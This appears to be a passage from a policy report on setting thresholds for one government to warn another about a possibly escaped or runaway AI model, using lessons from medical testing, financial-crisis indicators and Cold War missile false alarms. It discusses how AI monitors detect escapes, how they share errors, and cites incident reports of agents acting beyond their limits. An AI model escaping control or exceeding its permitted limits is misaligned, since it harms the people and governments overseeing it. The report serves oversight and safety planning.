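The improvement from 4.5% to 46% requires an independent review, one that does not fail for the same reasons as the monitor. Suppose instead that the review repeats the monitor's mistake in half of the false flags, perhaps because both rely on a log that mislabels authorised tests. Those 999 harmless events all pass, along with 5% of the other 999. Only about 7.5% of the alarms that pass both checks are then real. The review multiplies the odds that an event is real by only 1.7, instead of 18.

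This calculation assumes that the review still confirms 90% of the real events. According to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, tests that depend on each other in this way also agree more often on true cases, so the review might confirm more than 90%. But even if it confirmed every real event the monitor had flagged, the figure would only reach 8.3%.

Medical researchers have found that it is hard to keep tests from sharing mistakes. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* warns that a test repeated under the same conditions, perhaps with the same person reading it, may not be an independent observation, and recommends a different kind of test. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* notes that tests based on similar principles tend to agree more often on wrong diagnoses. Two AI models from the same developer that read the same log would probably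 have this problem, even if a warning described them as two sources.

A rare event can also remain unlikely after two good tests both come back positive. Swets and colleagues cite estimates for screening a company's employees for HIV when about 3 in 1,000 were infected. An employee who tested positive on both the screening test and the confirmatory test had only a 13% chance of having the virus.

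### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the event is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Sending the warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, while staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. Warning is therefore the better choice when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A single flag from the monitor has a 4.5% chance of being real, which is enough to justify a quiet consultation. If a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, the threshold is 50%, and even an alarm that has passed two independent checks falls just below it.

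Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. According to *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), treatment is justified when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable, but they want near certainty before they start chemotherapy (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*).

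Weather forecasters use a version of this calculation too. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) apply it to Aesop's fable, pricing an hour of six villagers' time at $60 and three lost sheep at $600. Because $60 is 10% of $600, the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, although up to nine in ten of his warnings could then be false.

M is easy to overstate because it includes only the damage that a warning would prevent. Similarly, B in the medical rule is the benefit of treating a sick patient, not the whole harm of the disease. Suppose a runaway model would do $10 billion of damage and a prompt call would let the other government avoid 5% of it, so M is $500 million. If a false alarm costs $10 million in disruption and lost credibility, the ratio of M to that cost is 50 and the threshold is 2%.

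A government that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high, because it bears the embarrassment of a false alarm while much of the damage from a miss may fall on the other country. If its own loss from a miss were only $10 million, the sender would wait until the probability reached 50%, even though the right threshold for the two countries together is 2%. This is a good reason to agree on the threshold in advance.

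Officers may also set very different thresholds if nobody gives them one. In a US Air Force study in the 1970s, more than 250 technicians at 17 bases inspected the same 149 metal specimens for cracks. Some wrongly flagged almost none of the uncracked specimens, and others flagged almost all of them.

### Separate bars for telling, declaring and acting

A phone call, a declaration of emergency and a shutdown need different thresholds because a mistake does more harm at each step. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a similar arrangement with two thresholds, which Pauker and others proposed for doctors in 1980. The doctor does nothing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, orders more tests if it is between the two, and treats at once if it is above the higher one. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*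 applies the idea to decisions other than treatment, including when to refer a patient to a higher level of care, which is probably the closest medical equivalent to calling another government.

Under the earlier assumptions, a consultation is justified at a probability of 2%. If wrongly declaring an emergency would do as much harm as failing to declare a real one, the threshold for a declaration is 50%. If wrongly disconnecting a data centre would do four times as much harm as wrongly leaving it running, the threshold is 80%. These ratios are illustrative, but in most incidents consultation is likely to have the lowest threshold and disconnection the highest.

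M also tends to fall at each step, because it includes only the damage that step would prevent beyond what the earlier ones prevent. Once Beijing knows about a suspected escape and is watching its networks, a delay in declaring an emergency does less damage. An early call therefore makes it safer to wait for better evidence before taking drastic action.

A threshold chosen for one purpose can stay in use for another that it doesn't suit. Swets and colleagues describe how manufacturers set the thresholds of HIV tests for screening donated blood, where a false positive wasted a pint. The manufacturers kept the same thresholds when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people. A company's threshold for opening an internal investigation could be just as unsuitable for an international warning.

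Gomez and colleagues criticise AI laws that apply only once harm is confirmed, because these laws miss incidents. Such laws in effect set the alert threshold close to 100%, which the cost rule would justify only if missing an incident did almost no harm compared with sending a false alarm.

### When nobody knows the base rate

The one-in-1,000 base rate is an assumption, and the true rate for runaway AI is unknown. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. None of the evaluations recorded everything needed to estimate how often agents exceed their limits, such as what happened on each attempt. The incident reports cannot provide a base rate either, because nobody knows how many harmless events the companies examined in the same period.

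A rate from one company might not apply to another. Bouke separates the chance that an agent attempts something outside its limits from the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the surroundings let the agent have an effect outside its limits. The same model could therefore escape much more often at a company with weak controls.

Testing alone is unlikely to settle the matter. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times if more than a billion people run agents continuously, yet ordinary tests would hardly ever produce it. Its method makes the failure more common by altering the model, then uses the results to estimate the original rate. The estimate could show how often a model fails in a particular way, but not what share of a company's alarms are real.

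Officials can still check whether a different base rate would change their decision. The table below shows the probability that an alarm is real if the base rate is ten times higher or lower and everything else in the example stays the same.

| Base rate | One flag | Two independent checks | Second check repeats half of the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 90% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 46% | 7.5% |
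| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 7.9% | 0.8% |

At the highest base rate, a single flag easily justifies a consultation, and two independent checks justify even disconnecting a data centre. At the lowest base rate, a single flag does not justify a consultation at the 2% threshold. Two checks do if they are independent, but not if the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes.

A single flag justifies consultation only if the base rate of real events is above about one in 2,400. Officials who cannot agree on the exact rate may still agree on whether it is above or below that threshold. To be 95% confident that it is below, they would need to screen about 7,100 events without finding a real one. Companies and governments should therefore record the harmless events they examine as well as the real ones. Without such records, they cannot use past data to set an alert threshold, as economists have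 done for financial crises.

Governments can also influence the base rate by choosing which events to screen. If they look only at models that have already contacted outside networks, a larger share of the events will probably be real escapes. But they may miss an escape that has not yet reached another network.

### Enormous losses and repeated false alarms

The receiver would learn nothing from warnings if the threshold were so low that every screened event triggered one. Some people will argue for a threshold close to zero because a runaway AI could do almost unlimited damage. In the original example, an event that the monitor has cleared still has about a one-in-19,600 chance of being real. If a miss did more than about 19,600 times as much harm as a false alarm, the rule would justify a warning about every screened event, including those the monitor had cleared.

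Counting only preventable damage reduces M, but M may still be enormous. The cry-wolf effect provides a stronger answer, because it makes the harm from a false alarm grow with the harm from a miss. Let k be the average number of future real events that the receiver will ignore because of one false alarm. F then includes k × M, and the bar cannot fall below k / (1 + k), however large M becomes. If 100 false alarms lead the receiver to ignore one real event, the bar cannot fall below about 1%.

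Nobody has measured k for warnings between governments about AI. Swets and colleagues report that aviation officials asked whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly, which is close to the monitor's one in 22. The number of calls matters too. A country that screened 1,000 events a year would consult its counterpart about 21 times, and about 20 of those calls would be false alarms. With 10,000 events, it would call about four times a week, which is probably too often for a channel meant for serious incidents.

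Raising the threshold for sending an alarm does not always help much. Roulston and Smith modelled people who respond less to warnings as the threshold falls. In one case, where strong evidence was common and people still responded to most warnings, the simple cost rule set the threshold at 1%, but the best threshold was about 30% and more than halved the expected cost. When strong evidence was rare and people acted only on near-certain warnings, raising the threshold cut the expected cost by less than 5%. Early warnings about AI are likely to resemble the second case, since the first evidence will usually be weak.

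Roulston and Smith favour giving people the probability itself, so that forecasters do not have to guess how people will respond. An AI notification could also state a probability. The sender might report a 5% chance that a model has escaped, based on one monitor and no independent check, and the receiver could then decide what precautions were worth taking. If 19 out of 20 such messages were false, the sender's estimates would have been accurate, and the receiver would have no good reason to trust them less.

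## Learning thresholds from past financial crises

Economists have far more past cases to learn from than AI officials are likely to have for years. *Early Warning System* (Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart, 2000) covers 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises in 25 countries. In a currency crisis, a country's money loses much of its value or its central bank spends much of its foreign reserves defending it. In a banking crisis, many banks fail or need rescuing at once. Economists have used records like these to choose warning thresholds since the 1990s, and later crises have shown how well those thresholds work.

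### The signals approach

The method that most later work builds on comes from Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*. They used 15 monthly indicators in 20 countries from 1970 to 1995, including exports, share prices and the real exchange rate, which is a currency's value after adjusting for inflation at home and abroad. The method has five steps:

1. Date the crises. A crisis occurs when an index of currency depreciation and reserve losses rises more than three standard deviations above its average.
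2. Give each indicator a trial threshold, expressed as a percentile of each country's own history, such as its most extreme 10% of months.
3. Count a signal in every month when the indicator is beyond the threshold.
4. Classify the signal as good if a crisis follows within 24 months and as noise if none does.
5. Try other percentiles and keep the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio.

Let A be the number of months with a good signal and B the number with a false one. C is the number of months without a signal in the two years before a crisis, and D is the number of calm months without one. The noise-to-signal ratio is:

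[B / (B + D)] / [A / (A + C)]

The top half is the false alarm rate, and the bottom half is the share of pre-crisis months that had a signal.

The method sets every country's threshold at the same percentile, but the level this represents varies by country. In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, a Federal Reserve study that reran the method, Edison (2000) gives the example of a 25% fall in reserves over a year. This would count as a signal in Korea and Thailand but not in Mexico, where the threshold was a loss of almost 50%.

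The table shows some of the original results and the share of crises caught in Edison's rerun. An indicator caught a crisis if it gave at least one signal in the 24 months beforehand.

| Indicator | Noise-to-signal ratio | Crises caught | Crises caught in rerun | Chance of crisis after a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | 0.19 | 57% | 44% | 67% |
| Exports | 0.42 | 85% | 77% | 49% |
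| Broad money relative to reserves | 0.48 | 80% | 63% | 46% |
| Real interest rate | 0.77 | 89% | 37% | 34% |
| Imports | 1.16 | 54% | 48% | 26% |
| Bank deposits | 1.20 | 49% | 32% | 25% |
| Lending rate relative to deposit rate | 1.69 | 67% | 28% | 18% |

The last three indicators are worse than useless, because their signals were more common in calm times than before crises. The real exchange rate has the lowest noise-to-signal ratio but missed 43% of the crises. A threshold chosen to minimise this ratio can still miss many crises, because the ratio doesn't require any minimum number to be caught.

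Dividing 1 by the noise-to-signal ratio gives the factor by which a signal multiplies the odds of a crisis. For the real exchange rate, this factor is about 5. That was enough to make a currency crisis more likely than not, because more than a quarter of all months fell in the two years before one. Banking crises were rarer, and Goldstein and colleagues found that a signal from the real exchange rate meant a 62% chance of a currency crisis but only a 24% chance of a banking crisis. The indicator was somewhat weaker for banking crises, but their lower base rate accounts for most of the difference.

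Edison took her data from the same IMF statistics as the original team, about two years later, but could not reproduce all the results. The real interest rate signaled 89% of crises in the original study and 37% in hers. She suggests that data revisions and different treatment of missing months may explain such gaps. She also searched only for thresholds that flagged the most extreme 10% to 20% of months. Most indicators ended up at 10%, the edge of that range, so their thresholds depended as much on her choice of range as on the data.

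### A test on the Asian crisis

A threshold should be tested on crises that were not used to choose it. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) tested how much warning three existing models would have given of the 1997 Asian crisis. Two gave no useful forecasts, while the third, the signals approach, did better.

Berg and Pattillo set the model's indicator thresholds using data up to April 1995 and combined the indicators into a single probability of crisis, giving more weight to the less noisy ones. They then tested the model on data from May 1995 to December 1997. With an alarm threshold of 50%, it caught only 4% of the 122 pre-crisis observations. With a 25% threshold, it caught 31 of them (25%), but 52 of its 83 alarms were false. A 25% threshold minimizes expected harm for a government that considers a miss three times as harmful as a false alarm.

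The alarms still contained some information. A crisis followed 37% of them, compared with 24% of observations without an alarm. The model was also moderately good at ranking countries by how hard the crisis would hit them. This suggests using such a model to decide which countries to examine more closely, as Edison also recommends.

A warning can affect whether the predicted crisis happens, and this distorts the warning system's record. Berg and Pattillo point out that governments or their creditors may respond to a signal and prevent the crisis, in which case the signal counts as false. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* describes the opposite problem, in which investors react to a predicted crisis and bring it about. If Beijing blocks a runaway model because Washington called, an evaluator who counts only damage will record a false alarm. The two governments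 should therefore record what the warned government did after each call.

### The credit gap

Bank regulators have adopted a simpler indicator, the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the difference between a country's ratio of private debt to GDP and the long-term trend of that ratio. A large gap suggests that lending has grown faster than the economy can support. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, publishes the gap regularly.

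The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) uses the gap to suggest how much extra capital banks should hold. The suggested buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 percentage points and 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets when it is above 10. In between, it rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

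A gap of 6 points therefore gives a buffer of 1.25%. A small error in the gap matters less here than it would with a single threshold, where it could make the difference between no response and a full one.

The evidence for the two thresholds comes from *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011), which tested the gap on 36 banking crises. A threshold of 2 points caught 89% of the crises with a false alarm rate of 38%, while a threshold of 10 points caught 67% with a false alarm rate of 11%. A crisis counted as caught if the gap crossed the threshold at any time in the three years before it. To avoid thresholds that miss too many crises, Drehmann and his colleagues looked for the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among thresholds that caught at least two thirds of them. The two-thirds floor was a judgement about what policymakers would accept.

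Crises occurred about once every 20 to 25 years in these data, so roughly 13% of quarters fell in the three years before one. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a crisis after an alarm at the 10-point threshold is therefore slightly under 50%. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann give about the same figure as a rule of thumb for the BIS indicators in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*.

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, sort economists' criticisms of the gap into three groups. These concern whether the gap suits the purpose of the buffer, how well it predicts crises (especially in emerging economies), and how to measure it. They accept many of the criticisms but argue that others rest on a misunderstanding of what the indicator is for.

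Nobody can directly observe the trend in the credit-to-GDP ratio, so the BIS estimates it with a statistical filter. It sets the filter's smoothing parameter to 400,000, which assumes that financial cycles last about four times as long as business cycles. *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap* (Kauko and Tölö, 2019) used almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that a much lower value worked best.

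An old boom also keeps a slow trend high for a long time. In June 2017, Spain's debt ratio was about 51 points below its trend, which still reflected the lending before 2008. A new boom would have had to close that distance before the gap could give any warning.

Aldasoro and colleagues tested the gap again on 30 crises and chose a threshold of 9 points, which caught 80% of the crises with a false alarm rate of about 21%. The samples and crisis dates differ from the earlier study's, so the gap has not necessarily become less accurate. In June 2017, the gap was above 9 points in Canada, China, Hong Kong and Switzerland. None had a systemic banking crisis in the next three years, although Chinese property developers began to default in 2021. Aldasoro and colleagues say that the gap often signals a crisis five to seven years ahead, and that their scoring counts such early signals as false even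 when the danger is real.

Some regulators have responded by depending less on warnings. According to A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Publishes Report on Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2024), they now set the buffer above zero even when risks are neither low nor high. This gives banks some protection against a crisis that no indicator predicts.

### Stating how much worse a miss is

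Alessi and Detken (2011), in *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles*, require policymakers to state how they weigh the two errors before choosing an indicator. The weight on misses is θ, a number between 0 and 1, and the weight on false alarms is 1 − θ. The loss from using an indicator is:

θ × (share of crises missed) + (1 − θ) × (false alarm rate)

A policymaker without any indicator could either warn all the time, with a loss of 1 − θ, or never warn, with a loss of θ. An indicator's usefulness is the smaller of these two losses minus the loss from using the indicator. If its usefulness is negative, the policymaker would do better to ignore it.

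The figures for the credit gap from Drehmann and colleagues give these results:

| Weight on misses (θ) | Usefulness at 2 points | Usefulness at 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.04 | −0.21 |

The higher threshold is slightly better when misses and false alarms have equal weight, and the lower one is better once θ, the weight on misses, rises above about 0.55. At 0.9, neither helps, because a policymaker that worried about misses should keep the protection on all the time.

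It is easy to choose θ wrongly, because it applies to rates and not to the number of errors. Suppose that missing a runaway AI is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. It is tempting to set θ at 50/51, or 0.98. But if only one event in 1,000 is real, there are far more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss an escape. The correct weight is:

θ = (b × M) / (b × M + (1 − b) × F)

Here b is the base rate, M the loss from a miss and F the loss from a false alarm, so θ is about 0.05. The monitor in the earlier example is useful at this weight. At a weight of 0.98, its usefulness would be negative, and the formula would wrongly favour warning about every event.

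### When turbulence looks like contagion

Financial crises often spread between countries, and economists have tried to detect this by checking whether markets move together more closely after a crash. *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* (Forbes and Rigobon, 2002) showed that this test can find contagion where there is none.

Suppose that share prices in one country always move by half as much as prices in another, plus some local noise. If a crash makes the second market much more volatile while the local noise stays the same, a larger share of the first market's movements will come from abroad. The correlation rises even though the link between the markets is no stronger. Forbes and Rigobon correct for this with:

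adjusted r = r / √(1 + d × (1 − r²))

Here r is the correlation during the crisis and d is the relative rise in the variance of the market where the crisis began. If r is 0.8 and the variance has quadrupled, d is 3 and the adjusted correlation is about 0.55. If the correlation before the crisis was also 0.55, the higher volatility explains the whole increase. If it was only 0.3, the link between the markets has probably changed. Forbes and Rigobon applied the correction to the 1987 US stock market crash, the 1994 Mexican devaluation and the 1997 Asian crisis, and almost all the apparent contagion disappeared.

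The formula assumes that the disturbance runs in one direction and that no outside event moves both markets. Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia argued in 2005 that the formula's treatment of local noise also makes real contagion too hard to find. With a different model, they found contagion from Hong Kong's 1997 crash to several other markets.

An AI monitor could make the same mistake as the naive test if it compared network traffic at a laboratory with traffic at a cloud provider and treated a higher correlation as a sign that a model was spreading. A large training run could make the laboratory's traffic much more variable and raise the correlation from 0.55 to 0.8, even though no model had moved. The correction would remove this false alarm, but it could also hide a real escape during the training run. Finding the model's weights on a machine where they should not be would be much stronger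 evidence of an escape, because it does not depend on the volume of traffic.

### Why the IMF did not warn in 2008

The 2008 crisis was a severe test of this approach. Rose and Spiegel, in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, compared 107 countries using possible causes from 2006 and earlier, such as house prices, bank regulation and foreign reserves. They could not link most of these causes to how badly countries suffered, even though their test was easier than a real forecast because it covered only where the crisis would hit, not when. Frankel and Saravelos (2010), in *Are Leading Indicators of Financial Crises Useful for Assessing Country Vulnerability?*, were more positive. They found that countries with larger reserves in 2007 generally fared better, and suggested that their results were stronger partly because they dated the crisis more precisely.

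Better indicators alone might not have led the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to give a clear warning. In 2011 its Independent Evaluation Office examined the Fund's work from 2004 to 2007 and blamed groupthink, intellectual capture and a belief that large rich economies were unlikely to have a major crisis. The IMF's regular exercise for spotting vulnerable countries covered emerging economies but not advanced ones. Departments did not share their findings well, and some economists thought they could go only so far in criticising the Fund's largest shareholders.

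The evaluators also found that IMF staff were reluctant to challenge officials in advanced economies because those officials had better access to banking data and many more specialists. Government officials could easily defer to an AI company for the same reason. If the company holds the logs and employs the only people who fully understand the model, officials will find it hard to question its assurance that nothing is wrong.

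In November 2008 the G20 countries asked the IMF to work on early warnings with the body that became the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. This led to the twice-yearly Early Warning Exercise, in which the IMF leads on economic risks and the FSB on risks in financial regulation and markets. Their staff use statistical models and consult investors, academics and officials. They select a few unlikely but very damaging chains of events, then brief finance ministers and central bank governors on possible responses. The exercise looks for weaknesses and possible triggers but does not try to predict dates. Outsiders cannot measure how accurate its warnings are because the briefings are confidential.

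### Whether machine learning does better

Machine-learning models can pick up combinations of indicators that a single threshold would miss. *Identifying excessive credit growth and leverage*, a later study by Alessi and Detken, selects the best indicators with a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. It then builds one simple tree from those indicators, so that policymakers can see each threshold.

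Later comparisons differ on how much such methods help. Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2019) tested several on banking crises in advanced economies over 45 years. The machine-learning models often fitted past crises very closely but predicted new ones less well than logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities. Bluwstein and colleagues (2023), using data on 17 countries from 1870 to 2016, found that most machine-learning models did better than logistic regression on cases not used to train them. The longer record may partly explain the difference, since flexible models usually need more examples. An AI agency with only a handful of escapes to learn from would find the task much harder than either team did.

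Economists usually estimate the probability of a crisis and then choose the threshold that would have worked best in the past. *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction* (2019) shows that thresholds chosen this way are unstable when new data arrive. Thresholds set in advance, based only on how the policymaker weighs misses against false alarms, worked as well or better on new cases.

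### Choosing an AI threshold with too few cases

This result matters for AI because governments can use the cost rule to set a threshold without data from past escapes. Two governments can agree today that a 2% chance of a runaway model justifies a call. They would still need to estimate the probability in each case, perhaps poorly, but the threshold would not change after every incident.

The British record shows why a threshold fitted to a few cases would mean little. Britain had two banking crises in the data that Aldasoro and colleagues used, in 1991 and 2007. A credit gap threshold of 9 points catches both. Once the threshold exceeds 11.5 points, it misses the 2007 crisis and the hit rate falls to 50%. With two cases, the hit rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If only a few AI systems had escaped, collecting more log entries from each escape would not solve this problem, because each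 escape would still count as one case.

Percentile thresholds would be useful for monitoring inside each company. Normal activity differs between laboratories, just as normal changes in reserves differ between Korea and Mexico, so a single level of suspicious traffic would not suit them all. But a percentile also fixes the number of flags. A company that screened 100,000 events and flagged the most extreme 10% would have 10,000 to investigate, whether or not an AI system had escaped. The percentile would have to be much stricter, and a flag should lead to an internal check, not directly to a call abroad.

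The best signal in the original currency study multiplied the odds of a crisis by about 5. If one event in 1,000 is a real escape, a signal that strong would raise the probability of an escape to only about 0.5%. That is well below the 2% threshold, so the signal would not justify a call by itself. An AI warning will therefore need either much stronger evidence than economists usually have or several independent signals.

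Governments can also borrow the Early Warning Exercise's use of scenarios. Twice a year, officials and outside specialists could choose a few plausible ways for a model to escape and ask which company or agency would see the first evidence of each. The answers would show where nobody is watching, and the exercise could begin before anyone knows how often models escape.

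## Checking an alarm before passing it on

An official who has agreed on a threshold still needs to work out how likely a particular alarm is to be real, and gathering evidence takes time. The best-documented cases of people doing this under pressure come from nuclear early warning. Between 1960 and 1983, American and Soviet officers several times received false reports of missile attacks and had minutes to decide whether to pass them on. The US government has declassified many of its papers on these alarms, including memos written within days of them.

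### The American conference ladder

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater, described a network that relied mainly on two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch. Ground radars then tracked the missile itself, starting several minutes later if it was a land-based Soviet missile. Most of the data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers; the Pentagon's command centre; and a backup in Maryland.

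Dual phenomenology is the rule that two different kinds of sensor should agree. A heat sensor may register sunlight glinting off a cloud as a rocket motor, but a radar will detect nothing there. Two satellites of the same design could both give the same false alarm.

When something looked like a possible attack, officers at the four posts held a conference call. There were three levels:

1. In a missile display conference, duty officers compared their data until NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat.
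2. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began precautions to help forces survive an attack.
3. A missile attack conference brought in the president.

Hart and Goldwater counted the calls at each level:

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 |
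| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers held nearly seven routine conferences a day. Sensors had picked up something real but harmless, or technicians had repositioned or reconfigured them. Of the 147 possible threats, about one in 37 reached the second level. Later figures show a similar drop between levels. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses yearly counts for 1977 to 1983 that add up to 999 display conferences on possible threats and six threat assessment conferences.

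The official counts differ slightly. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists a threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980, but the defense secretary's memo from that month records only a display conference that day.

In the standard procedure that Barrett and colleagues describe, officers move to a threat assessment conference when a second kind of sensor supports the first. In practice, they sometimes did so without that support. Of the four conferences in the Senate report, one followed a report from a single radar, which had mistaken a falling rocket body for a missile launch off Oregon, and two followed computer faults, with no supporting evidence from any sensor. William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call about the radar report at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling"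 Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left, and later called the experience "chilling".

### The moon, a test and a faulty chip

On 5 October 1960, a radar at Thule in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles heading for North America. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, NORAD went to its highest alert level until officials worked out that the radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says officials recognised the mistake quickly.

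The radar was working. A radar pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and come back, so a computer could mistake the late echo for the reflection of a newer pulse from something much closer. Repeating the measurement would not have helped, because the moon would have kept reflecting the pulses. The United States had no warning satellites in service to provide a second kind of evidence.

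On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and the other command posts showed a mass Soviet attack because software that simulated one for testing had somehow fed the live displays. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person or a computer had caused it, although many accounts attribute it to someone loading the wrong tape.

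Officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the display did not match the sensors. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but working radars had detected no missiles and satellites had detected no launches. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described this to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), and wrote that officers had conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to give its assessment.

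Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president on board. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown wrote in his memo that no nuclear forces did. Brown had reason to sound reassuring, but he was writing in secret to a president who could check, so his account is probably more accurate.

The three alarms of 1980 came from a chip worth 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to check that the lines worked. It had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On 28 May the false numbers appeared for six seconds and nobody acted. On 3 June they set off a much longer response, which Brown described to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980):

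- At the start, the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2 missiles, then 200.
- Within two minutes, the command ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- After six minutes, the same display showed 2,020 missiles.
- After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200. The duty officer called a display conference, and the screen then showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.
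- The duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific Command launched its airborne command post.
- After 32 minutes the conference ended, and a minute later so did the bomber alert.

This alarm probably led Odom to wake Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with a report of 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better with a call at 3 a.m., because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

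Officers had three reasons to disbelieve the June numbers. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD's own screens showed nothing unusual because they received the data by another route. This helped expose the error, but it also meant NORAD's staff could not see the numbers they were sending.

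Hart and Goldwater found that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false. The response still lasted half an hour, partly because the Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under standing procedures, the conference required the Pacific Command to prepare its aircraft for takeoff. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Officials handling an AI alarm should be able to tell senior people that it is false without using the procedure for reporting a serious one.

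On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the bomber crews started their engines again. A software guard had been installed after the earlier alarm, but it did not catch the error. This time the alert lasted 17 minutes.

NORAD then removed the missile numbers from its filler message and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. The Strategic Air Command required its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting crews. A US-China channel will need regular test messages too. They should look nothing like a real warning, and the sender should be able to see exactly what has arrived at the other end.

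### Petrov's judgement in 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles, eventually five. *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (Global Issues, 2019) recounts that Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, declined to pass the alert on as an attack. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered reflected sunlight as missile launches, according to Barrett's RAND paper *False Alarms, True Dangers*.

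Petrov later said that he did not trust the new system and doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Ground radars had detected nothing, but this was weak evidence at first, because the missiles would not yet have been visible to them. He said in interviews that he was certain the alarm was false only after about 23 minutes, when nothing had arrived.

He had therefore reached the right answer before the second kind of sensor could confirm it. His argument about the number of missiles depended on knowing what an attack should look like. Soviet and American officers had studied each other's plans for decades, but nobody knows what a typical AI escape looks like. An engineer who dismisses an alarm because a runaway model "would not do that" has much less evidence for that judgment.

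American officers also reasoned this way in June 1980, when they noticed that the numbers followed no logical pattern. Hart and Goldwater asked whether these officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come just before it. An unfamiliar pattern in an AI case is a good reason to look for more evidence rather than close the case.

### What a second sensor cannot settle

Barrett identifies two kinds of false alarm that the two-sensor rule does not stop. One kind starts outside the sensors, as the chip's false alarms did, so a display can show an attack that no sensor has reported. Officers can catch these by checking the raw sensor data, which is how they exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980.

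The other kind of false alarm comes from events that resemble an attack. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible paths of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Even if satellites and radars had both confirmed that it was a missile, their data would not have shown why it had been launched. The same was true of the Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995.

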